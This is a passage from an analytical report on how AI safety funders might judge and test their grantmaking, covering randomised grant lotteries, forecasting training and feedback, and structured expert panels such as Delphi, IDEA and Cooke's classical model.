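Recording predictions in advance makes this mistake less likely. *Forecasting the Results of Experiments* (DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt, 2020) suggests comparing a result with what experts predicted instead of with no effect. A finding that a popular method does nothing would then be informative. The paper collected 772 predictions about three experiments in development economics and found that the survey's design could change the answers. People predicted an average effect of 0.21 standard deviations when the slider went up to 1, and 0.12 when it went up to 0.5. A funder who compares forecasts from different rounds should use the same form each time.

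### Following the proposals that funders reject

No safety funder appears to have published both its scores for rejected proposals and what happened to those proposals. Tracing rejected applicants, as Cortes and Lawrence did with rejected papers, would be a cheap way to start. But unlike rejected papers, which are already written, rejected projects often never happen. Those that go ahead have usually persuaded another funder, so they are likely to be better than those that don't.

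The only way to find out what typical rejected proposals would have achieved is to fund some of them at random. A funder could score every proposal, exclude any that might do harm, fund its favourites as usual and choose a few of the rest by lottery. Several years later, specialists who didn't know the scores or which projects were chosen by lottery would judge the results.

This needn't be very expensive. Suppose the scores in Brooks's grantmaking.ai round, which funded about 6% of applications, had a correlation of 0.5 with value measured in powers of ten. Suppose also that half the variation in the specialists' verdicts was error. About 30 random grants would then give an 80% chance of detecting that the chosen projects were better. At that round's average grant size, they would cost around $900,000, less than 0.1% of what Coefficient Giving is on course to commit in 2026. If the correlation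 were only 0.25, the test would need more than 100 projects in each group, so several funders would have to combine their results.

A lottery among proposals with similar scores would measure the effect of the grants rather than whether the scores predict success. Only luck would separate the winners from the losers, so any difference in what the two groups later achieved could be attributed to the funding. Fang and colleagues suggested that the NIH could identify the best fifth of proposals and choose among them at random, and noted that New Zealand's Health Research Council already used a lottery for its Explorer Grants. A safety funder that can't tell which of its borderline applicants are better would lose little by using a lottery, as long as it kept the scores and also tracked the applicants it didn't fund.

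## Does feedback make funders better forecasters?

If a lottery showed that a funder's scores barely predicted success, the funder would want to know whether its staff could learn to do better. Supporters of recorded predictions expect grantmakers who write down probabilities and later see the results to gradually correct their errors. People do learn this way in some jobs, but in others they only become more confident.

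### When experience produces skill

Daniel Kahneman, who documented errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who studied experts with excellent intuition, such as fire commanders, compared their views in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They had expected to disagree, but both concluded that real skill requires an environment regular enough to contain reliable clues, and long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. A burning building usually gives signs that it is about to collapse, and a nurse who suspects that a baby has an infection soon sees the blood test. Share prices offer no such clues, because any public information that predicted a price would already have changed it.

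The results of research grants are only partly predictable. A team that has delivered on time before will probably do so again, which helps funders forecast whether it will meet its milestones. The value of safety research is harder to predict because it depends on what AI companies and governments do years later, and Kahneman and Klein think long-term political events are close to unpredictable. The field is also changing so fast that a clue that helped funders predict a project's value in 2022 may be useless now.

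Funders wait years for feedback on the projects they support and usually never get any on the ones they reject. The feedback can also mislead them. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century doctor who often correctly predicted which patients would develop typhoid, because he was infecting them by examining their tongues with unwashed hands. Similarly, a funder who predicts that a team will thrive, and whose support then attracts other donors, helps to make the prediction come true.

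Experts are often skilled at only part of their job. Auditors may be good at checking unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting fraud. A grantmaker could likewise become good at predicting hiring dates and wrongly conclude that they can also recognize important research. Seeing the results of their grants may not correct this mistake. Kahneman once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and he still felt sure that he understood each new candidate even after figures from the officer school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless.

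When clues are weak, a simple formula can predict better than an expert because it uses the clues the same way every time. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons, mostly in psychology and medicine. Formulas did better in about half of them, and experts did better in eight. A safety funder could try a formula for predicting milestones, but to build one for the value of research it would need many similar projects whose value somebody had measured.

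### What an hour of training achieves

The best evidence that forecasters can improve comes from the Good Judgment Project, which won a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the project's first two years. The project assigned volunteers at random to a training module or to none, and to work alone or with others. The probability module took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. The volunteers then forecast, for example, whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by the end of 2011.

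Mellers and colleagues used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, so this table halves their second-year figures. Lower scores are better:

| Forecasters | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| In a team, no training | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| In a team, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
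| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

The first week is closest to a grantmaker's situation, because grantmakers usually forecast once, before any news arrives. Among people working alone, trained forecasters scored 9% better than untrained ones in that week, but trained teams scored slightly worse than untrained teams. Training had a statistically clear effect throughout the first year's questions, but only in the middle weeks of the second year's.

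In a four-year study, *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that training improved forecasting accuracy by 6 to 11%. The gain lasted through each season of roughly eight to ten months. The project supplied a new version of the training module each year, so the results don't show how long the effect of one session would last. The analysis also left out people who had answered 30 or fewer questions in a year. If training affected who kept going, the trained and untrained groups were not perfectly comparable.

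A 10% improvement would lower Open Philanthropy's overall score from 0.217 to about 0.195, which would be worth an hour of a grantmaker's time. Better calibration could provide at most 0.004 of that reduction, so most of it would have to come from better separating likely events from unlikely ones. Mellers and colleagues found that training improved both.

The most useful lesson was probably to look for comparable cases. In the fourth year, people's forecasts were more accurate when they said they had done this, but the module's lessons on politics showed no such benefit. Safety funders rarely have ready-made base rates, but they could calculate some from their own records, such as the share of two-year grants that produced a paper on time.

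Calibration training depends more on practice. People put probabilities on answers to trivia questions, see the correct answers at once and try again. Muehlhauser took a short course of this kind with two people from other organisations, who began grossly overconfident and scored perfectly on the last set of questions. Hubbard Decision Research, which sells the course, reports that 80% of the more than 1,000 people it has trained become perfectly calibrated within hours. It also cites a controlled but non-randomised trial in which trained people made better forecasts of real events. This evidence is encouraging but weaker than the tournament's, and trivia questions provide the quick, clear feedback that grants lack.

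### Practice, feedback and selection

The tournament didn't test whether people learn from being scored, though it is often cited as evidence that they do. Trained and untrained forecasters could all see their own Brier scores and a leader board, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the scores from the effects of everything else the groups had in common.

Chang and colleagues found that people who had already spent at least a year making scored forecasts had no significant advantage over newcomers. People who revised their forecasts more often were more accurate, but they had chosen to put in the extra effort, and their later revisions could draw on more recent news.

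The largest differences appeared when the project selected its best forecasters. After the first year, it put the most accurate 2%, whom it called superforecasters, into five teams of 12. Their scores didn't slip back towards the average the following year, so their earlier success wasn't just luck. But they also worked with one another and made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. The gap between their scores and everyone else's therefore reflects their ability, their teammates and their effort. According to *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), the best forecasters reasoned better, were more open-minded and treated forecasting as a skill that needed sustained effort.

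Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting tournaments*, credit the project's victory to selection, training, teamwork and the way it combined forecasts. Selection is harder for a safety funder to copy. The best 2% of the world's 30 to 60 full-time AI safety grantmakers would be about one person, and the project ranked its forecasters after 85 questions had closed in one season.

### How grants differ from tournament questions

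The tournament's forecasters answered precise questions that other people had written and that stayed open for an average of 102 days. They could revise their answers whenever news arrived, and their opinions didn't affect the outcome. By contrast, Muehlhauser found that in 2019 most of Open Philanthropy's grant forecasts were imprecise, because the things that mattered most to a decision were very hard to define. Investigators also wrote their forecasts quickly and seldom had base rates.

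Grantmakers are at a disadvantage because they forecast only once, at an early stage. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* reports that tournament forecasters' confidence roughly matched their accuracy. But when they called an outcome certain early in the forecasting period, they were right only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% near the end.

Even carefully written questions about AI can take years to resolve. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts on 111 questions about AI progress. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, reports that only 69 had resolved by June 2023.

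Grantmakers do have the advantage of being able to ask applicants about their plans in detail. Muehlhauser wasn't sure that grant outcomes are inherently harder to predict, since some grants rely on stable trends, while control of a parliament often changes hands. The tournament is good evidence that brief training helps with short, clear questions, but nobody has shown that the gain carries over to grants.

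### How slowly a grantmaker learns

Take a grantmaker whose 70% predictions really come true only 55% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the grantmaker needs this many results:

[(1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / (0.7 − 0.55)]² ≈ 77

If the true figure were 60%, it would take about 170 predictions. One 70% prediction per grant is a fair guess, since Open Philanthropy's write-ups usually had three to eight predictions and about one in six of its scored predictions fell in the 60–70% band. At that rate, a grantmaker who makes 15 grants a year would need about five years to write 77 such predictions, and the last would take another two years to resolve.

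Grantmakers who learn from fewer results can more easily draw the wrong conclusion. If a perfectly calibrated grantmaker makes ten predictions at 70%, there is a 15% chance that five or fewer will come true, and the grantmaker might wrongly become more cautious. The overconfident grantmaker has a 27% chance of seeing seven or more come true and concluding that nothing is wrong. Open Philanthropy had 743 scored predictions, but when Prieto pooled them to look for overconfidence, the intervals still overlapped with perfect calibration.

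Funders can get results faster, at a price:

| Method | Time to get 77 results | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| One grantmaker, predictions due after two years | About 7 years | Nothing, but it is very slow |
| Ten grantmakers' results pooled | About 2.5 years | Knowing who is overconfident |
| One grantmaker, four half-yearly milestones per grant | About 2.5 years | Closeness to what the funder values |
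| Practice on 77 old grants, 20 minutes each | Just over three working days | Realism |

Pooling a team's forecasts can lead to bad advice. If 70% predictions come true 70% of the time for half the team but only 40% of the time for the other half, the average is 55%. Telling everyone to say 55% instead would make the first half's forecasts worse. Half-yearly milestones on the same grant also tend to succeed or fail together, so 77 of them contain less information than 77 separate grants.

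Practising on old grants seems the most promising form of feedback. According to Muehlhauser, Royal Dutch Shell gave its geologists old files on possible drilling sites, with the results removed, and asked how likely each site was to contain oil. The geologists reportedly became well calibrated. A safety funder could do the same with old proposals, though somebody would first have to score the outcomes. Experienced staff would recognise the famous projects, so the exercise would suit new staff best. The files would also mostly cover projects that were funded, and would come from years when money was much scarcer.

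### What funders have tried

Open Philanthropy took forecasting more seriously than most funders. In 2016 Muehlhauser commissioned a calibration app for its staff and the public, encouraged staff to join prediction markets and tournaments, and planned sessions where an experienced facilitator would help them make forecasts. By 2019 many staff had done several hours of calibration training, and some had taken a Good Judgment workshop.

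Open Philanthropy's calibration dashboards may help individuals who are badly calibrated, but they help much less with resolution, where the organisation was weakest. Prieto doubted whether better resolution would be worth the extra time.

In 2019 Muehlhauser also searched for evidence about forecasts of ten years or more. He found a few systematic reviews of old forecasts and commissioned another, but learned little from any of them. The forecasters had rarely given probabilities, and he usually couldn't compare their forecasts with a simple baseline. Hardly any of the research could show which methods had improved accuracy.

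Muehlhauser thought Philip Tetlock's earlier study of political experts came closest to what he needed. Kahneman and Klein had concluded from it that long-term political forecasting is impossible, because the experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Muehlhauser noted that the experts' accuracy fell towards chance over about five years, but by less than he had assumed. He decided that Open Philanthropy should keep making long-range forecasts and eventually learn from its own record. Open Philanthropy started forecasting grants in 2016, so its earliest ten-year forecasts would only be coming due now.

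GiveWell also planned to train its researchers in forecasting, but neither GiveWell nor Coefficient Giving appears to have published a comparison of its staff's accuracy before and after training or feedback. The effect of feedback on AI safety funders' forecasts therefore appears to be untested. Coefficient Giving could roughly compare accuracy before and after feedback using its own database, though any change might come from different questions or different staff.

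### Safe questions and safe grants

Scoring forecasts could also make grantmaking worse. A well-calibrated grantmaker expects a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.0475 on an event with a 95% chance and 0.25 on one with a 50% chance. Grantmakers can therefore improve their average by forecasting easy questions, such as whether a large organisation will still exist next year, or by avoiding risky teams. For a funder that hopes for rare large successes, making fewer risky grants could lose far more value than better forecasts would add.

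A funder can remove much of this incentive by having an outsider forecast the same event and counting only the difference between the two scores. If the outsider says 50% and the true chance is 65%, a grantmaker who says 65% will beat the outsider by 0.0225 on average. If both say 95% about a safe event, the grantmaker gains nothing. The tournament did something similar by comparing forecasters with others who had answered the same question.

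Blame can cause a different problem by making forecasters overcorrect. In *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions?*, Mellers and Horowitz point out that intelligence analysts were criticised for missing the warnings of the September 11 attacks, then for reporting weapons in Iraq that didn't exist. They think analysts respond to each accusation by leaning the other way, which makes improvement impossible. A grantmaker blamed for one embarrassing grant might similarly reject the next unusual project, however good it was.

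People usually reply that funders can keep scores separate from pay and promotion. The tournament paid its forecasters a fixed amount whatever their accuracy, and training still helped, although the leader board gave them some reason to compete. Scores are harder to keep separate in an office where a manager can see everyone's dashboard. A colleague who doesn't manage any of the grantmakers could hold the individual scores and give managers only team totals. This would weaken the incentive to be accurate, but it seems worth doing to keep grantmakers willing to take risks.

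Funders can also prompt staff to write harder questions. In Klein's "premortem", a team imagines that its plan has failed and spends two minutes writing down why. Staff could turn each reason into a prediction, which would help correct a gap in Open Philanthropy's records, which contain too few forecasts about bad outcomes.

### A trial that funders could run

*Expected Utility Forecasting for Science Funding* (2023) suggests that science reviewers forecast the chance and value of different outcomes, partly because scoring could make them more accurate over time. Safety funders could test this by giving two groups the same practice but showing only one of them the results:

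1. Several funders recruit grantmakers, regrantors and researchers who might become regrantors. Everyone takes the same hour of probability training.
2. Each person forecasts 30 milestones on current grants that somebody else manages. An outsider writes the questions, all due within nine months.
3. Each person forecasts 40 outcomes from old grants. Half the participants, chosen by lot, see the result after every forecast. The others see the results when the trial ends.
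4. Everyone forecasts 30 new milestones, also due within nine months. An independent scorer compares the two groups' accuracy on these, after allowing for their accuracy on the first 30.

The trial would need about 76 people for an 80% chance of detecting a benefit as large as that of training in the tournament's first year. This assumes a correlation of 0.7 between people's scores in the two rounds, which is a guess. At five minutes per forecast, each person would spend a little over eight hours forecasting, plus the training. At $100 an hour, the forecasting time would cost about $63,000 in total. Recruiting people would be harder than paying them, because 76 is a large share of the field. If feedback helped only half as much, the trial would need about 300 people, so failing to detect a benefit with 76 wouldn't show that feedback is useless.

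The old grants could also include pairs of finished projects that specialists have compared. Participants would forecast which project the specialists judged more valuable. This would give them practice at judging value as well as delivery. The organisers should use only pairs on which the specialists independently agreed, because feedback based on one reviewer's taste could teach participants to copy that reviewer.

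## Do structured expert panels improve on individual judgement?

Feedback can improve grantmakers' judgement only slowly, and a funder may have to decide next month. The funder could instead ask several people about the same proposal and combine their answers. Teamwork helped more than training in the forecasting tournament, but anyone could check the answers to the tournament's questions within months.

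Combining judgements helps because people make different mistakes. Suppose a judge's error in valuing a project, measured in powers of ten, has two independent parts, each with a typical size of 0.5. One part is the judge's own, such as a misreading of the proposal. The other is common to everybody in the field, such as too much faith in a fashionable approach. One judge's typical error is then √(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.71, or a factor of about five. Averaging six judges lowers it to √(0.25 + 0.25/6) = 0.54, or a factor of 3.5. With sixty judges the factor is still 3.2, because averaging doesn't reduce the error they share.

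Funders can use structured expert elicitation to try to improve on a simple average of experts' scores. They can have the experts exchange evidence without copying one another, or give the better judges more weight.

### Delphi and the IDEA protocol

The oldest of these procedures is Delphi, which *Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces to a paper from 1963. It usually works like this:

1. A coordinator sends every expert the same questions, and they answer privately.
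2. The coordinator sends back a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, without names.
3. The experts revise their answers or explain why they won't.
4. The coordinator repeats this until the answers settle or an agreed number of rounds is over.

Anonymity makes it easier for a junior researcher to disagree with a famous one. It also allows very large panels, such as the 272 experts in the Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The main danger is that if the coordinator keeps going until the panel agrees, experts may agree because they are tired of arguing.

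The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a newer version of Delphi that doesn't require experts to agree. Experts first study the question alone and write down private estimates. They then see the group's anonymous estimates, discuss the differences and each give a second private estimate. The coordinator combines these second estimates with a formula. According to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, help experts share evidence and encourage critical thinking.

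In IDEA, experts also give each estimate in four parts, to reduce overconfidence. For the lie detector, an expert might say that the lowest plausible share of lies it will catch in a new model is 40%, the highest is 80% and the best guess is 65%. The expert then says how likely the range is to contain the true value, perhaps 60%. To compare experts, the coordinator can stretch every range to the same level of confidence. To go from 60% to 90%, the coordinator multiplies the distance on each side of the best guess by 1.5, which gives a range of 27.5% to 87.5%.

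*Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* cites research showing that sharing information improves Delphi-style forecasts. Some of IDEA's developers say in *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* that IDEA helps groups predict accurately which research findings will replicate. This is encouraging for funders, although forecasts of a safety project's value can't be checked against a definite result as replication forecasts can.

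A full IDEA panel can take a lot of time and effort. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used one to estimate how AI might help criminals. Its ransomware model alone required each expert to give 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, and the process took weeks or months. A panel that values ten proposals needs far fewer estimates, but a funder still couldn't run one for every $30,000 grant.

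### Cooke's classical model

Delphi and IDEA usually weight every expert equally. Confidence is a poor basis for unequal weights, since *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* notes that more confident people are no more accurate on average. Roger Cooke's classical model instead weights experts by how well they answer questions with known answers. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) report that it helped guide decisions during the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat, and that panels have also used it for aviation safety and public health.

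The analyst begins with about ten calibration questions. These are numerical questions from the experts' field whose answers the experts don't know but the analyst does, or soon will. For each one, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value. The experts then use the same format to answer the questions the funder cares about.

Each expert then gets two scores, one for statistical accuracy and one for information. The accuracy score is roughly the chance that a well-calibrated expert would have done at least this badly through bad luck. The information score is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower. The analyst multiplies the two scores, drops anyone whose accuracy score is below a threshold, and uses the products as weights.

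Suppose two experts answer ten calibration questions and then estimate the chance that an AI company will adopt the lie detector:

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True values below the expert's range | 1 | 3 |
| In the range, below the middle estimate | 4 | 2 |
| In the range, above the middle estimate | 4 | 2 |
| Above the expert's range | 1 | 3 |
| Statistical accuracy | 0.83 | 0.0018 |
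| Information | 1 | 3 |
| Weight | over 99% | under 1% |
| Estimated chance of adoption | 10% | 40% |

The combined estimate of the chance of adoption is 25% with equal weights and about 10% with performance weights, which count B less because B's narrow ranges missed six of the ten true values. If the grant is worth making only when the chance of adoption is at least 20%, the team would get the money under equal weights but not under performance weights.

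A few answers can change the weights a lot. If B had missed only four true values, two on each side, B's accuracy would have been 0.10, B's weight 27% and the combined estimate 18%. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) warn that removing a single question can change an expert's accuracy score by a factor of three or more.

For safety research, calibration questions could include:

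- What percentage of the lies did a particular detector catch, in an experiment that is finished but unpublished?
- What percentage of a funder's 2023 grantees released their code within two years?
- How many of the 20 projects in an old grant round have AI companies cited in their safety reports?
- How many times as valuable as project Y did independent specialists judge project X to be?

The first two questions would be easiest to score, but only the last directly tests judgement of value. A funder should ask that one only about pairs of projects on which the specialists agreed.

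### The 2022 experiment on AI safety grants

The most direct evidence about AI safety is *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*. Sempere asked six researchers whose judgement he trusted to value the grants about four years after Open Philanthropy made them. He refers to nine grants but lists only eight, worth about $4 million in total. The ninth, scholarship support for Michael Cohen and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, appears in the results.

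The researchers gave relative value estimates, which state how many times more valuable one grant was than another. They were asked to judge each grant's counterfactual value in hindsight. Such estimates don't require anyone to agree on how much a grant reduced the risk of extinction. They may also hold up better if people later change their minds about what counts as a benefit.

In the first method, pairwise comparison, a researcher used an app that showed two grants at a time. The researcher estimated the ratio of their values, and the app calculated a single scale from the answers. These answers could be inconsistent. For example, someone might say that grant A is worth three times as much as B and B four times as much as C, which implies that A is worth twelve times as much as C, but then say that A is worth only five times as much as C.

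The second method used a tree of comparisons. Sempere had put the grants into groups, such as AI governance and abstract alignment research. Researchers compared each grant with a reference grant in its group, and compared the groups with a year of work by Paul Christiano. One participant also guessed that a year of Christiano's work reduces existential risk by 0.03%.

The same person often gave different answers under the two methods. Five researchers used both methods on all nine grants, which produced 45 pairs of ranges, and in 19 of those pairs the ranges didn't overlap. One researcher had six non-overlapping pairs out of nine, and another had only one.

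This shows that the ranges were too narrow, even though nobody knows the grants' true values. Two ranges that don't overlap can't both contain the true value, so at least 19 of the 90 ranges (21%) must have missed it. Ranges with 90% confidence should miss only 10% of the time. The instructions may have been part of the problem, because Sempere couldn't remember making clear whether he wanted actual or expected values. His way of combining the pairwise answers also failed when a researcher thought a grant might have done harm.

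The researchers then looked at both sets of answers and gave a best guess. About a month later they discussed the grants for an hour and divided roughly 100 units of value among them. After the discussion, different people's ranges mostly overlapped. For the grant to GovAI, they were:

| Low end | High end |
|---|---|
| −16 | 54 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 180 |
| 23 | 233 |
| 41 | 124 |
| 48 | 90 |

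All six ranges include the values from 48 to 54. But the lowest range also includes the possibility that the grant did harm, and a range as wide as 0.1 to 1,000 overlaps with almost any other.

We also can't tell how much the discussion changed, because the earlier comparison was between two methods used by the same person and the later one was between different people. Sempere reported averages for the first best guesses and medians for the final ones, which makes them hard to compare. One researcher missed the discussion and only read the notes.

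### Agreement without an outcome

Even if the discussion brought the researchers' estimates closer together, it may not have made them more accurate. Sempere had given the researchers a briefing on the grants that included some of his own opinions, which he later thought might have anchored them. They were also his friends or colleagues, so they probably already shared some assumptions. There was no known result to check the final estimates against.

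Discussion can even make a panel's estimate less accurate while making it look more reliable. In the earlier example, averaging six judges reduces the typical error from a factor of five to a factor of 3.5. If the other five adopt the most persuasive judge's estimate, the disagreement disappears but the typical error returns to a factor of five. Copying helps only if the group has correctly identified the person who knows most about the grant. Sempere considered both possibilities and called convergence a "weak and positive" signal of accuracy, which seems about right. He suggested asking a separate group to value the same grants, but that would only test whether the two groups agree.

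The experiment showed that the method is cheap. Sempere estimated that it took 20 to 40 hours in total, or about 2.6 to 4.9 hours per grant. At $100 an hour, each evaluation would cost under $500, less than 2% of a $30,000 grant. He thought the method could be useful for quick evaluations and for finding disagreements, but recommended explicit pathway models for important decisions.

### What grantmakers thought a researcher was worth

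Relative estimates avoid the need for a unit of risk, but people still need a shared understanding of what they are comparing. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* shows how easily misunderstandings arise. A blogger asked readers with experience in AI alignment, and especially in grantmaking, to value various goods in terms of one extra technical researcher graduating from a programme like MATS. The blogger kept 50 of the 61 responses, and most of the other 11 came from people who had failed a comprehension question.

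One of the goods was $1 million for a capable grantmaker who shared the respondent's values. The median answer implied that a new researcher was worth $125,000. The blogger said that the estimates varied widely and that there were reasons not to trust the median. One commenter noted that even $100,000 was four to five times the cost of adding a person to a MATS group. Another replied that this ignored the earlier training that other people had paid for.

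Readers disagreed most about policy. According to the survey's medians, improving US AI policy by 5 percentage points was worth about as much as $8.1 million, 13 technical academics or 32.5 good video explainers. One reader found this extremely implausible, since the US government can make rules for all the leading AI companies. Another thought the videos might well achieve that improvement, because "5%" was so badly defined and current policy was so poor. A third said that researchers who fitted the survey's description of an exceptional person could differ in impact by a factor of over 10,000.

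An IDEA discussion would probably have exposed these ambiguities before the final answers, but the survey had only one round. The results barely changed when the blogger gave more weight to people with more experience and to those he trusted more. Weighting by performance might still have changed them, but nobody had tested the respondents on questions with known answers.

### How well performance weights do on new questions

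Cooke's model is hard to test because people use it for questions that nobody can answer yet. Colson and Cooke therefore tested it on the calibration questions from 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. They used 80% of each study's questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. Performance weights got a better combined score than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two were equally good, the probability of a result at least this strong would be about 0.001.

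The combined score rewards narrow ranges as well as accurate ones, though. On the test questions, performance weights produced much narrower ranges than equal weights (about twice as informative), but the ranges were somewhat less reliable (about 75% of the statistical accuracy). A funder who mainly wants to avoid overconfidence might reasonably prefer equal weights.

Cooke invented the method, so tests by other people are especially useful, and some are less favourable. One early test found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck, and another found no significant difference across 40. Cooke objects that removing one question at a time made these tests unfair to his method. Suppose expert A says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and B says 20%. After five heads and five tails, they deserve equal weight and their combined forecast is 50%.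 If an analyst leaves out one tail, the other nine tosses favour A by four to one, and the combined forecast for heads rises to 68%. The test then scores this forecast on the missing tail. Leaving out a head has the opposite effect, so the method looks bad even though its forecast from all ten tosses was sensible.

In these studies, the best expert in a panel typically had a combined score 1.84 times that of the equally weighted panel. This overstates the best expert's advantage, because the analysts used the same questions to pick the best expert and to make the comparison. But it suggests that a panel's average forecast can be worse than its best member's when the other members are poor forecasters. Colson and Cooke, in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, report that under a third of the experts in these studies were statistically accurate.

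So a funder who knew which grantmaker had the best judgement might do better to rely on that person than on a plain average, but identifying that person is difficult. The 33 studies asked for quantities like infection rates, and the experts' records on such questions gave analysts some indication of how they would do on the next question of the same kind. Nobody has shown that a record on checkable questions identifies people who can judge the value of safety research.

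### Forecasting the success of science proposals

*Predicting Progress* (Wu, 2024) describes a pilot that is a closer comparison than Cooke's studies, which did not involve choosing grants. Metaculus and the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, recruited 20 experts to each review one of five life science proposals, and received 19 complete reviews. Reviewers imagined that each project would receive $50 million over five years.

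Each reviewer forecast the chance of success, scientific impact and social impact of each of two milestones. Impact scores ran from 1 to 10, and each extra point meant twice as much impact. This lets a funder compare a likely modest result with an unlikely large one. For one proposal, reviewers gave the first milestone an 88% chance of success and the second, more ambitious one a 36% chance. Based on their scores, the second milestone still accounted for about 62% of the proposal's expected impact.

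Wu's published formula for two independent outcomes assigns a project no impact if both succeed, which must be a mistake. For the one proposal with two such outcomes, the formula would reduce the expected impact from about 61 units to 34.

About two-thirds of the reviewers liked the method or thought it worth pursuing, leaving aside complaints about how short the proposals were. Several were pleased that they judged separately whether a project would work and whether it would matter. Others said their numbers felt like guesses. Some pointed out that a team could meet a vaguely worded milestone without achieving much.

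The pilot shows that scientists can make these forecasts without much help, but it can't show whether the forecasts are good. It had no comparison group or panel discussion, and the proposals weren't competing for real money. The scientists predicted how a panel will judge the proposals' impact in 2032. Wu suggests that a government agency could collect such forecasts during its normal reviews without letting them affect decisions, then compare the proposals it funded with those the forecasts favoured. A safety funder could do the same in its next round.

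### Expert forecasts of energy costs

Unlike the pilot, energy research has results. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checks experts' old cost forecasts for six energy technologies against the actual costs in 2019. It also makes forecasts with simple models that assume costs will keep falling at the same rate as in the past, either each year or each time total production doubles.

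The models' ranges contained the real costs much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their middle forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies. Both sets of forecasts underestimated how fast costs would fall for almost every technology, and a larger panel wouldn't have removed this shared error.

In *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from CMCC, a research centre involved in the work, Meng warns against concluding that models usually forecast better than experts. The comparison covered few technologies, and some of the experts' ranges contained the real cost. The comparison also didn't test panels against individuals. The models needed years of cost data, and safety research has no similar record of how much each past project reduced risk.

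The energy researchers have since found a better use for experts. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a study in which experts judged how complex a technology's design was and how much each installation needed customising. The researchers then used the record of similar technologies to predict costs. The predicted ranges overlapped with 83–100% of the actual costs for solar and wind power. A safety panel could likewise estimate how much computing a lie detector needs, or whether a company could use it without retraining its models. Somebody would first have to collect data on which past safety methods companies adopted.

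### Averages and unusual projects

The Long-Term Future Fund's voting rule could reject a project that one member loved, but a panel can avoid this by combining its scores differently. Suppose four reviewers use the pilot's doubling scale:

| | Scores | Average score | Median score | Average impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual project | 9, 4, 4, 4 | 5.25 | 4 | 140 |
| Solid project | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 64 |

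The solid project has the higher average and median scores. But if the funder converts each score into impact before averaging, so that a 9 counts as 512 and a 4 as 16, the unusual project is worth more than twice as much. Many panels use the median because it reduces the influence of outliers, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) does this with its first-round estimates. That makes sense if an extreme estimate is probably a mistake, but a funder hoping for rare large successes may be looking for projects with extremely high estimates. Converting scores into impact also makes it easy for one overexcited reviewer to determine the result, so the funder should check that reviewer's record and reasons before paying.

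A panel can also report the spread of its answers instead of a single number. The S-process goes further by letting one enthusiast direct money. Panels can accidentally hide disagreement if they average the ends of people's ranges. If one expert's 90% range is 1 to 10 and another's is 91 to 100, this gives a range of 46 to 55, which neither of them believes. Colson and Cooke report that Bamber and colleagues tested this method on the same 33 studies, and that it failed the test of statistical accuracy in 18 of them. The funder should average the probabilities instead, which keeps both groups of values in the combined forecast.

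Reviewers sometimes disagree only because they have read the question differently. In the science pilot, one proposal was to build a tool for recording a worm's nerve cells, and then a model that predicted the cells' behaviour. One reviewer gave the model milestone a lower score for scientific impact than the tool milestone, apparently because they were judging the model without counting the tool. Discussion can resolve this kind of disagreement. If reviewers still give a 9 and three 4s after an hour of discussion, the disagreement is probably real, and an average score would have hidden it from the funder.

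### A test with safety proposals

None of this evidence shows whether a panel would choose better safety research than a capable grantmaker. A funder could test this directly by having different people judge the same proposals in three ways: one person alone, the plain average of six people working separately, and six people using the IDEA protocol. The plain average is needed because the panel might do better than one person just by having more people. The funder would assign judges to the three methods at random, choose all the projects to fund by lottery, and later have specialists judge those projects blind, as in the earlier test of rejected proposals.

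The test would have to be large. Suppose one person's scores have a correlation of 0.35 with the specialists' later verdicts, and any two people's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. The correlation for the plain average of six people would then be:

0.35 / √((1 + 5 × 0.5) / 6) ≈ 0.46

A funder would need about 375 funded projects to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement over one person. At $30,000 each, the projects would cost about $11 million, most of which would pay for research the funder might have wanted anyway. Showing that discussion improves on the plain average would take even more projects, unless its effect is at least as large as the improvement over one person.

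The same test could include a panel of language models at little extra cost. *Scalable Delphi* mentions an earlier study in which models' ratings correlated moderately with people's but were too positive. Six copies of one model would probably share most of their errors, so the panel should use models from several companies.

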